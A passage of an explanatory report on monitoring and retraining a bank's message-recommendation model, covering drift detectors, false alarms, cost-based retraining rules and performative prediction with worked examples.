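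DDM also works poorly for click predictions. Hardly any customer is more likely than not to click a message, so a model that must predict yes or no will almost always predict "no click", and its error rate will roughly equal the click rate. When clicks fall, the error rate falls too, which looks like an improvement. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) says drift detectors should respond only to increases in error, so in this set-up DDM would raise no alarm as customers lost interest.

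ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps recent results in a window of varying length. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than a limit ε, it reports a change and discards the older part. In the basic version, with n₀ older results, n₁ newer ones and n in total:

ε = √((1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n / δ) / 2)

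Here δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 5,000 displays in each part and δ at 0.002, ε is 5.8 percentage points, so a click rate of 4.0% could fall to zero without triggering an alarm. To detect a drop of 0.4 points, ADWIN needs about 1.4 million displays in each part. The whole bank collects that many in a day and a half, but a group of 5,000 customers would take about nine months. Versions of ADWIN that account for the rarity of clicks need less data.

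### How the detectors compare

Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets with known drift. ADWIN was best at catching drift but prone to false alarms, while Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted more slowly. All the detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift, and none was best on every measure. The researchers used default settings, which probably put some detectors at a disadvantage.

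*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), a preprint that mostly uses artificial data, reports very different results for DDM. DDM's false-alarm rate was 65%, compared with 18% for ADWIN and 13% for Page–Hinkley. ADWIN also missed 60% of the changes in one type of data. The choice of prediction model may explain part of the disagreement. When Iovine and colleagues ran DDM on the same data with two different models, it raised a false alarm once every 238,456 data points with one and once every 1,408 with the other.

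The bank therefore can't rely on a published false-alarm rate and has to measure the rate on its own data. Its log doesn't record when drift began, so it can insert artificial drift into real data at known points, a method from *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). For example, the bank could take a quiet month from its log, shuffle customers' balances from the 15th onwards, and count how often each detector raises an alarm before and after that date. Even if a detector passes this test, the bank can't use it alone to decide whether to retrain, because it doesn't account for the cost of retraining, as Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) note in *When to retrain a machine learning model*.

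### False alarms from many segments

Separate click rates for each group of customers reveal problems that an overall average hides, but small groups produce more false alarms. Suppose the bank has 5,000 customers in each of 100 towns and checks each town's click rate every day against the 3.6% threshold. If the true rate is 4.0%, the standard error of one day's rate is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 5,000) = 0.0028, or 0.28 percentage points

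The threshold is 0.4 points, or 1.44 standard errors, below the true rate. The measured rate will fall below it by chance in about 7% of checks, so the bank will get about seven false alarms in each daily round of 100 towns. The trigger for the whole bank doesn't have this problem, because with seven million displays a week the standard error is only 0.007 points.

If each alarm triggered retraining, the bank would retrain for seven towns a day for no reason. The retraining would also appear to work, because those seven towns would average about 4.0% again the next day whatever the bank did.

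Several rules reduce the number of false alarms. The table shows how each would perform, and how likely it would be to catch a real fall in one town from 4.0% to 3.2%:

| Rule | False alarms per round of 100 towns | Chance of catching the fall |
|---|---|---|
| One day below 3.6% | 7 | 94% |
| Four-day average below 3.6% | 0.2 | Over 99%, after four days |
| One day below 3.09% | 0.05 | 33% |
| Two days in a row below 3.6% | 0.5 | 89%, after two days |

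The third rule corrects for the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm in a round to 5%, the bank divides 5% by 100 and allows each town a 0.05% risk, which lowers the threshold to 3.09%. With this threshold, it would miss the real fall on two days out of three. If the bank can wait four days, the four-day average detects nearly every such fall, but with 0.2 false alarms per round instead of 0.05.

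Requiring two breaches in a row works only if the two measurements don't overlap. A seven-day rate shares six of its days with the previous day's rate, so a single unlucky day can cause several breaches in a row. All the figures also depend on customers clicking independently of one another, but a local holiday changes a whole town's behaviour at once, so the bank still needs its calendar.

False alarms also accumulate over time. At a rate of 0.05 per daily round, the bank would still get about 18 a year. Sequential tests limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes one that checks only for performance losses larger than a stated tolerance, which also prevents alarms over real but trivial changes. Sequential tests can be slower to detect drift. In Oda's experiments,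 one raised no false alarms but took 20% longer than repeated ordinary tests.

### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Inputs can drift without harming a model, for example when the model gives little weight to the input that changed. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. The data shifted in later years, but the model's performance fell little or not at all. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, similarly found that 190 of 428 inputs in fraud data shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy. Drift did harm another model in the hospital study, which was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and became clearly worse as the researchers added patients of other ages.

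Retraining achieves little when only the inputs change. When Oda changed only the inputs, retraining on 2,000 new labelled examples (inputs with known outcomes) raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. When he changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in one type of data, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%.

Harm can also occur when the inputs don't drift. If a rival bank offers twice the interest on savings, customers may stop clicking the savings message, and no method that examines only inputs can detect this. Some harm doesn't affect clicks either. If the bank makes its loan more expensive, customers may click the loan message as often as before but miss more payments. To detect this, the bank would need data on missed payments or an early indicator of them.

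A detector that uses missed payments will be at least 90 days late. In Oda's tests, delaying the outcomes by 1,000 data points delayed the detection of concept drift by exactly 1,000, but didn't affect the detection of drift in the inputs.

### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

Recent methods try to identify harmful shifts from inputs alone. Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, creates many plausible variants of the model in use and measures how often they disagree with it on new inputs. Frequent disagreement suggests that the new inputs differ from the model's training data. D3M raises an alarm when the disagreement rate exceeds nearly all the rates measured on familiar data.

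The researchers compared D3M with seven other methods on shifts known to harm performance. On medical images from different hospitals, with 50 new images per test, D3M detected the shift in 99% of tests, and the other methods in 23% to 96%. On everyday photographs that differed only subtly from the training images, the best method detected 83% of shifts, D3M 74% and four of the others 5% or less. On a heart-disease dataset, with ten new patients per test, the best method detected only 38% of shifts. D3M's results also varied more between runs than the other methods' did. The bank has far more data than this, but it would still need to test such a method on its own past shifts.

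Other methods estimate how well the model is performing, which would be more useful to the bank than an alarm. Leest and colleagues tested two of them on data from the music service, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. One method, importance weighting, assumes that the customers have changed. The other, optimal transport, assumes that only the recording of their data has changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate, alongside the error from simply assuming that performance had stayed the same:

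| What really changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, its estimate was worse than assuming no change. When both kinds of change occurred, neither method helped. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, which used simulated recording faults. The method requires records of data pipeline faults, such as which database links failed and when, so the bank would need to log those faults as carefully as it logs clicks.

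## Deciding when to retrain

Retraining takes computing power and staff time, and each release may put a worse model into use, so a drift alarm alone isn't reason enough to retrain. The bank can choose among six rules:

| Rule | At the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Retrain every 14 days | Retrains even when nothing has changed |
| Performance threshold | Retrain when the click rate falls below 3.6% | Starts only after performance has dropped; reacts to chance and seasons |
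| Drift detector | Retrain when ADWIN reports a change in the model's errors | Can miss slow changes; ignores costs |
| Cost-based rule | Retrain when keeping the old model would cost more than replacing it | Needs estimates of both costs |
| Continuous small updates | Adjust the model slightly after every reaction | Leaves no finished model to test before release |
| Schedule with extra triggered retraining | Retrain every 14 days, or sooner if the click rate falls below 3.6% | Can retrain too often without a limit |

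*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes an advertising system that combines a schedule with a trigger, but only to refresh its model's summaries of users. The system recomputes a user's summary whenever that user clicks an ad, and everyone else's once a week. The model also needs retraining, because a six-month-old version lost 3.40 points of the system's measured gain, which did much more damage than slightly outdated summaries.

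### How schedules, thresholds and detectors compare

Dasari compared a fixed schedule, an error threshold and ADWIN with never retraining, in 3,933 simulation runs. At each step, a model made one prediction and the true outcome arrived immediately afterwards. Each rule could trigger at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per run. Training and releasing a new model took between 11 and 520 steps in the main experiments. During that time the old model stayed in use, and no other retraining could start.

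One data stream was artificial, with 10,000 examples and drift that began halfway through. The other two had 50,000 examples each from real records of network attacks and loan defaults, but Dasari added artificial drift to them. The drift was abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 steps in the artificial stream) or recurring (switching back and forth between two states).

The table shows accuracy after the drift on the artificial stream, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings:

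| Rule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The schedule was clearly best for abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, the threshold led by 4.1 points. A trigger tends to fire soon after each switch, while a schedule matches the switches only by chance, but the lead could still be random variation. On the real streams, the schedule had the highest average accuracy, at 0.844 for network attacks and 0.704 for loans, compared with 0.758 and 0.667 for the threshold and 0.712 and 0.692 for ADWIN. These differences are less certain because Dasari had only three versions of each real stream.

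The threshold rule failed because it used 66–77% of its budget before the drift, when there was nothing to correct. It fired when the model got more than 27% of its last 200 predictions wrong, but the normal error rate was already 23.8%. With 200 predictions, the standard error of that rate is 3.0 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal. Chance alone would push about one in seven windows of 200 predictions over it.

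Longer delays improved the threshold rule's results. Under abrupt drift with the 11-step delay, the rule retrained 11.7 times on average before the drift and never after it, and its accuracy of 0.493 was hardly better than never retraining. With the 520-step delay, it couldn't retrain as often, but it retrained 3.7 times before the drift and 4.2 times after it. Its accuracy rose to 0.717, slightly above the schedule's average of 0.703. A minimum gap between retrainings would therefore probably have removed much of the schedule's advantage over the threshold rule.

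The bank's own seven-day threshold is much less exposed to chance, but it could still waste retrainings on paydays and Christmas.

ADWIN failed because it needs a clear contrast between older and newer results, and gradual drift doesn't provide one. In runs with gradual drift, it used only 30% of its retraining budget. Long delays blocked some of the few retrainings it called for, and its use of the budget across all types of drift fell to 23%.

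If retraining takes slightly longer than the interval between scheduled retrainings, the delay can halve the number completed. With a budget of 20 retrainings over 10,000 steps, one was due every 500 steps. If each took 520 steps, the previous one was still running when the next was due, so the system skipped every other retraining and completed only about ten. Similarly, if the bank planned to retrain every seven days but needed eight days to train, test and release a model, it would get a new model every 14 days. In Dasari's runs, the loss of accuracy was small, at less than one point for abrupt and gradual drift and 4.9 points for recurring drift.

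### Continuous updates and the limits of the study

When the model also updated slightly after every outcome, the choice of retraining rule hardly mattered. On the artificial stream, accuracy after the drift was 0.771 with the schedule, 0.772 with either trigger and 0.774 with no retraining. None of 54 comparisons between rules met Dasari's standard for practical importance, which required, among other things, a gap of more than two points. The small updates had already adapted the old model by the time a new one was ready. On the loan data, scheduled retraining did slightly worse than none (0.702 against 0.715), because it fitted each new model to a small set of recent loans and lost what the old one had learned.

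The bank could update its model on clicks in this way, but not on missed payments, which it sees only after 90 days. It also could no longer test a model before customers see its choices. If the log stopped recording clicks on the savings message, the live model would immediately start learning from the false zeros.

Dasari examined five real data sets and rejected three, including the fraud data described earlier, whose inputs drifted without a consistent loss of accuracy. A company that retrained in response to that drift might have gained nothing. ADWIN, which monitored the model's errors, also did badly on the fraud data. In 51 of 54 trial settings, it used its whole budget on false alarms before the drift, because only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, which made the error rate fluctuate widely. Clicks at the bank are almost as rare. Because Dasari kept only data sets in which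 drift harmed the model, the study can't show how often companies need to retrain.

The study has other limits. It is a preprint by a single author and tested only a linear model. More complex models may respond differently to small updates. It also assumed that every outcome is known immediately, even for loans, which can take months or years to default. Dasari expects such delays to make triggers perform worse. In the study, the model's predictions had no effect on later data, whereas the bank's choice of messages shapes the data for its next model.

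### Evidence from other experiments

Triggers did better in some other experiments. *Modyn* (2023) found that performance thresholds worked well on yearbook photographs when outcomes were available. A threshold of 80% accuracy triggered retraining slightly later than one of 85% and produced a better model, presumably because the training data then included more examples from after the change. The bank faces the same trade-off, because if it retrained the day after interest rates rose, nearly all its training data would come from before the rise.

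Detectors can also save computing time. *Mitigating ML Model Decay in Continuous Integration with Data Drift Detection* (2023) compared drift-triggered retraining with a baseline on ten data sets from software testing. Drift-triggered retraining took less time on all ten and less than half the time on four.

Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, compared seven approaches on eight forecasting data sets, with three kinds of model. Their own method, PILOT, learns from past forecast errors to predict when errors are about to rise. It had the best average rank with all three kinds of model. Among the other approaches, a fixed schedule ranked best with two kinds of model, and ADWIN ranked narrowly best with the third.

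Kwak and colleagues then tested whether PILOT's timing mattered by spacing the same number of retrainings evenly. Even spacing did worse than PILOT on seven of the eight data sets and worse than never retraining on four. The results on those four are hard to interpret, because the schedule in the main comparison did better than never retraining on all of them, in two cases with about as many retrainings. The experiment does show that retraining can make a model worse, so more retraining isn't necessarily safer.

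The performance measure can matter as much as the retraining rule. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested a rule that learns from experience when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The rule updated the model 169 times when it was rewarded for improving accuracy, but only eight times when it was rewarded for improving the F1 score. The second version also achieved a better F1 score (0.23 against 0.18). Most flights arrive on time, so a model can have high accuracy while missing most of the delays.

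The same experiment provides weaker evidence that learned rules beat schedules. In the main comparison, the learned rule had a higher F1 score (0.21) than a schedule that updated the model about six times as often (0.17), but the schedule had slightly higher balanced accuracy, which gives delayed and punctual flights equal weight. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.51, and guessing would score 0.5.

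### A ten-day schedule

A simple calculation can help the bank set its schedule. Suppose each retraining costs as much as 20,000 clicks are worth. Suppose also that the daily loss from staleness grows by 400 clicks each day, so the model loses 400 clicks on the first day after a release, 800 on the second and so on. If the bank retrains every n days, it loses an average of about 200n clicks a day. Measured in clicks:

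Cost per day = 20,000 / n + 200n

The cost is lowest when the two terms are equal:

n = √(2 × 20,000 / 400) = 10 days

| Days between retrainings | Retraining cost per day | Staleness cost per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 7 | 2,857 | 1,400 | 4,257 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 14 | 1,429 | 2,800 | 4,229 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

The bank doesn't need to get the interval exactly right, because retraining every 7 or 14 days costs only about 6% more than retraining every 10 days.

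With such a steady decline, the bank's existing trigger would also work fairly well. The seven-day click rate would reach 3.6% on day 13 and fall below it on day 14. However, if training, testing and release take five days, customers would see the old model's selections until day 19. Scheduled retraining can start five days earlier to allow for this delay, but a threshold can't trigger retraining until performance has dropped.

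### Rules that weigh costs

Performance rarely declines this steadily, so cost-based rules estimate the loss from recent data. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposed an early one called CARA. It measures the current model's errors on recent examples, giving the most weight to examples that resemble the cases the model now has to predict. It then subtracts the same figure for the model's training data to get the staleness cost.

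Mahadevan and Mathioudakis explain the weighting with the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If studio apartment prices change, the firm's model gets worse on average but not for its customers' queries, so the staleness cost stays low.

To compare the staleness cost with the cost of retraining, the company has to express both in the same unit, for instance by deciding that five seconds of computing are equivalent to 150 wrong predictions. CARA has three versions. The first retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the staleness cost accumulated since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third at a fixed interval. Each version uses older data to find the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost.

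On three real data sets, the total cost of CARA's threshold version was 6% to 26% higher than that of the best decisions in hindsight, compared with 74% to 286% higher for ADWIN. ADWIN's predictions were more accurate on all three data sets, averaged over the retraining costs tested, but CARA had a lower total cost because it retrained less often.

Regol and colleagues object that CARA assumes that the task stays equally difficult and that the data hardly change. It also chooses its settings once, from old data, and doesn't revise them. They define the total cost over a number of periods as follows, with c as the cost of one retraining, N as the number of predictions per period and e as the cost of a wrong prediction:

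Total cost = e × N × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods)

α = c / (e × N)

When α is 1, a retraining costs as much as a whole period in which every prediction is wrong.

The UPF method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of models that the company hasn't trained yet. It fits a simple regression to past results, using the training date of each model, the date of each prediction and the recent shift in the inputs. It then estimates one range for the total cost of retraining now and another for waiting. To guard against bad forecasts, it picks the option whose range has the lower 95th percentile.

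The table shows results for predicting electricity prices over eight periods, with costs in units of e × N:

| Rule | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best decisions in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at low and high retraining costs because it doesn't take cost into account. UPF adapted to the cost better than CARA did, but when the cost was low, it still retrained less than half as often as was optimal.

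UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven data sets, and CARA had the lowest on the seventh, which covered flight delays. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on a data set of fake reviews. A company that misjudges α may not lose much, because on the one data set where the researchers tested this, only a large misjudgement raised the total cost by more than 1%.

When Kwak and colleagues tested both methods independently, neither consistently beat scheduled retraining or ADWIN. However, they ranked the rules by forecast error rather than total cost, so avoiding expensive retrainings barely improved a rule's rank.

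Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings that can be worthwhile:

Number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L)

Here T is the number of periods, and L is the most the error rate can change when the training data is one period newer. With T = 12, α = 1 and L = 0.01, the limit is 12 − √100 = 2.

The number of worthwhile retrainings can be much lower than the limit. In this example, a model retrained in period 6 can reduce the error rate by at most 0.06 in each of the seven periods from 6 to 12. That saves at most 0.42, while the retraining costs 1. Even retraining in every period would save no more than 0.78, so the company shouldn't retrain at all. The formula is therefore useful for ruling out frequent retraining, but a limit of two doesn't mean two retrainings are worthwhile.

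### When a release can harm customers

These formulas have no separate term for the risk that a new model harms customers. Suppose 2% of the bank's releases send the loan message to many more people who are short of money, and the bank values the resulting harm at 3,000,000 clicks. The expected harm per release is 60,000, three times the cost of retraining. Adding it to the earlier calculation doubles the best interval:

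n = √(2 × (20,000 + 60,000) / 400) = 20 days

Releasing every 20 days instead of every ten reduces the bank's releases from 36 to 18 a year, and lowers the chance of at least one harmful release in a year from 52% to about 30%.

Better testing could reduce the risk without leaving the model stale for so long. If spending an extra 10,000 on testing each release cut the risk from 2% to 0.4%, the full cost of a release would fall from 80,000 to 42,000. The best interval would then be about 14 days, and the total cost per day would fall from 8,000 to 5,800.

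Such a calculation can be falsely reassuring. Customers bear most of the harm, so a bank that counts only its own losses will set the figure too low. Longer intervals aren't always safer, because waiting 20 days to replace a model that is already harming people prolongs the harm. The bank therefore needs a way to withdraw a model without waiting for the next retraining.

A new model may also lack something useful the old one learned. For example, a model trained only on data from spring and summer may choose badly at Christmas. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) propose testing how well algorithms retain old patterns through repeated retraining and how quickly they learn new ones. The bank could use such a test to estimate this risk before choosing a retraining interval.

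### Limiting how often the system retrains

Whichever rule it chooses, the bank should set a minimum gap between releases. PILOT, for example, waits at least 100 hours after each retraining. The gap has to be longer than the time needed to train, test and release a model, or the system will skip retrainings, as happened in Dasari's runs. It should also be long enough to show the effects of the last release. The bank's early indicator of missed payments is overdrafts within 14 days of a loan, so with a release every ten days, it would replace each model before it had this information. It would also release eight more models before it saw the first missed payments from loans made under the first one, compared with four more if it released one every 20 days.

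A cap on triggered retraining is also useful. If a trigger keeps firing, retraining may not be solving the problem, and someone should investigate before the system retrains again.

The bank could combine these limits by retraining every 20 days and checking the data whenever the click rate falls below 3.6%. It would retrain early only if the checks found a real change in customers' behaviour and at least 14 days had passed since the last release. After two early retrainings in a quarter, a member of staff would have to approve any more. Dasari suggests schedules with extra triggered retraining as future work but didn't test them, so the bank would have to try this rule on its own past data first.

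## How retraining on its own results changes what the system learns

Suppose the bank tests two new messages, A and B, by showing each 100 times. A gets 6 clicks and B gets 4. From then on, the app shows only the message with the higher recorded click rate, which is A. But B's true click rate is 8%, and A's is 5%. With those true rates, A would get more clicks than B in about 16% of such tests.

After another 10,000 displays of A, the log contains about 506 clicks from 10,100 displays of A, a rate of 5.0%, and still 4 clicks from 100 displays of B. The app would switch to B only if A's recorded rate fell below 4%. That could happen by chance in the first few hundred displays but becomes less likely as the data on A build up.

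Retraining doesn't correct the mistake, because each new model learns from more data on A and the same 100 displays of B. If the bank trains only on the last month's data, the new model has no data on B. The retraining trigger doesn't fire either, because A's click rate settles near 5%, above both the 3.6% threshold and the bank's usual 4.0%. If 5,000 customers see the message each day, the bank gets 250 clicks instead of 400, and its dashboard doesn't show the loss.

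The bank can't detect this kind of lock-in from the log, which would look the same if B's true rate were 4%. It can find out only by showing B again, for example by making a small share of its choices at random.

In this example, the bank's knowledge of its customers' tastes gets worse, but the tastes themselves stay the same. A system's choices can also change how customers behave. The theory of performative prediction covers both effects.

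### Data that depend on the model

Most machine-learning theory assumes that a model can't affect the data it predicts. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives examples of two kinds of feedback loop in which it does. Predicting that a visitor will like a video is self-fulfilling if the platform then displays the video prominently. Predicting light traffic on a road is self-defeating if drivers then switch to that road.

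The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made economic forecasting impossible, because people react to a published forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Suppose the bank predicts what share of customers will open a message, and the app displays the message more prominently when the prediction is higher. On a graph of the actual share against the prediction, with both running from 0% to 100%, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the rising diagonal somewhere, and at that point the prediction equals the outcome it produces.

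Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, applied this idea to models that a company keeps retraining. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that the company records while it uses model θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. Retraining on the latest data then gives:

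θ(next) = the θ′ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ′) over data z from D(θ)

The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever models the company used before. Retraining is therefore a fixed rule that turns one model into the next, and the company applies it repeatedly. A performatively stable model is one that the rule leaves unchanged.

### When repeated retraining settles

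Whether the sequence of models settles depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most ε × d apart. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance by which one would have to move the points of one set to obtain the other.
- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the data shift by a distance s, the slope changes by at most β × s. The same limit applies when the parameters shift.
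- Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the less the lowest point moves when the slope changes.

Take two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεd. The lowest points of these losses are the two retrained models, which are at most βεd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings the two models closer together. This gives the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues:

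ε < γ / β

When this condition holds, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance to the stable model to about a thousandth of its original value. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if the feedback is stronger than the condition allows, or if the loss isn't smooth or strongly convex.

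A model with a single parameter shows both outcomes. Let θ be the predicted number of times a month that the average customer opens the savings message. Without any push from the app, customers would open it twice. The higher the prediction, the more often the app shows the message, and each predicted opening leads to ε additional real ones. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome, so:

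θ(next) = 2 + εθ

Both γ and β are 1 here, so the model should settle when ε is below 1. The table starts from a first model that predicts no openings. The last column shows self-defeating feedback, in which customers tire of a message that the app shows too often:

| Retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.1 | Self-defeating, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
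| 3 | 3.50 | 6.62 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 9.28 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 12.21 | 1.38 |
| In the long run | 4 | Grows without limit | 1.33 |

With ε at 0.5, the model settles at 4, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. It would also settle there if it had started at 10. With ε at 1.1, the formula's result grows forever. In practice, the app shows only about 30 messages a month, so growth would stop once customers saw only the savings message.

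Customers open the message more often after every retraining, so the bank's trigger would never fire as openings rise to 12 a month. The dashboard would show a model that keeps improving. At that point, only two of the 12 openings would come from interest customers had without the push.

Content-selection models often don't meet the conditions of this theory. Many are neural networks, whose loss isn't convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits the bank better, since customers react to the messages they see, and two networks with very different parameters can choose the same messages. The bank would also have to estimate its ε from how the data changed after past releases.

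### What a stable model can get wrong

A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest loss on the data that results from using it. A model can be performatively optimal without being stable, or the reverse. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same example can be adapted to two kinds of bank customer. Without any influence from the model's predictions, savers would open the savings message 60% of the time and spenders 40%. Each percentage point that the model predicts above 50% raises the actual share by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

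For savers, the stable model predicts 62.5%, which matches the real share (60% + 0.2 × 12.5 = 62.5%). The optimal model predicts 66.7%, but the real share is then only 63.3%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.2333 against 0.2344, because the exaggeration makes savers' behaviour easier to predict. "Optimal" in this theory therefore means best on the chosen measure, which a model can achieve partly by changing how people behave.

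With weak feedback, the two models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that L is often so large that this limit is not useful, and constructs a case in which retraining reliably converges to the worst possible model.

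The case is purely mathematical, but it could plausibly apply to the bank. Let θ be the prominence of a message, from 0 to 1. Customers' interest rises with prominence and equals 0.75θ. The bank's gain is interest × prominence, minus θ²/2 for the screen space used. At full prominence, interest is 0.75 and the gain is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible.

Retraining treats the recorded interest of 0.75 as fixed. If interest did stay at 0.75, cutting prominence to 0.75 would raise the gain to 0.28. But interest drops to 0.56 once the message becomes less prominent, so the gain falls to 0.14. The next retraining cuts prominence to 0.56 and the gain to 0.08, and further retraining moves both towards zero. Here ε is 0.75, so the convergence condition holds. If the system retrains whenever the gain drops, each retraining lowers the gain and so triggers another.

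A company can easily check whether a model is stable. It collects data while the model is in use, fits a new model and sees whether the new one does better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking whether a model is optimal is much harder. The company would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that model itself would produce.

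The choice of message A over B is stable in this sense. The data on A show that it still earns 5%, so every new model picks it again. A model that shows the loan message to everyone who is short of money could be just as stable, since those customers keep clicking and their clicks support the choice. If the bank's trigger has not fired for months, the system may be working well, or the loop may only have reached a stable state.

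*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of retraining a system from the effect of using it at all. Comparing successive models reveals only the first effect, which is close to zero at a stable point, however large the second is. This month's model at the bank could produce the same number of missed payments as last month's, while both produce far more than the bank would see if no model chose its messages. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't define this second effect because it only compares models with one another.

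### Why cut-offs can prevent a stable point

The argument that some prediction always comes true requires the outcome to change without jumps as the prediction changes, and cut-offs create jumps. Suppose the bank's staff phone every borrower whose predicted risk of missing payments is 20% or more and offer easier terms. If 10% of one group miss payments when called and 30% do when not called, no single predicted risk for that group can come true, because any prediction below 20% leads to a rate of 30% and any other prediction leads to a rate of 10%.

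If the model predicts that 30% of a group will miss payments, staff phone the group and only 10% do. The next model, trained on the latest data, predicts 10%, so staff stop phoning and 30% miss payments. The following model then predicts 30% again. No prediction comes true, because any figure of 20% or more leads to 10% missing payments and any lower figure leads to 30%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between two models forever. A drift detector would find a large, real change after every release, and retraining in response would cause the next one.

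Such jumps occur in real data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

Choosing the message with the highest predicted click rate also works like a cut-off. If the savings message leads the insurance message only slightly, a tiny change in the model can switch the customer to the insurance message. Across a million different customers, these switches may happen gradually enough for the data to change smoothly. But if a large group has nearly identical inputs, the whole group can switch at once.

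As with the overdraft indicator, the bank can avoid the problem by treating borrowers with and without a call separately. In this case, it would predict each borrower's risk both with a call and without one. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest a similar fix for lenders that make risky borrowers riskier by charging them more, which is to predict the risk of default at a given interest rate. They add that this doesn't help if customers change their finances to get a better score.

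### New results on strong feedback

Several papers from 2026 study feedback too strong for the original convergence condition. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable model in such cases is, in general, as hard as finding an equilibrium in a game with many players and strategies, for which no one knows a fast method. This is true even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model. The paper also proves that a method that learns only by retraining may need an exponential number of retrainings.

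These are worst-case results for models with many parameters, each of which has to stay within fixed limits. A particular company may still be able to find a stable model easily. In the example with ε = 1.1, a stable value is easy to find by solving θ = 2 + 1.1θ, which gives −20. But the bank can't use a negative number of openings, and retraining moves away from it. If the app can show at most 30 messages a month, 30 is also stable, and retraining reaches it.

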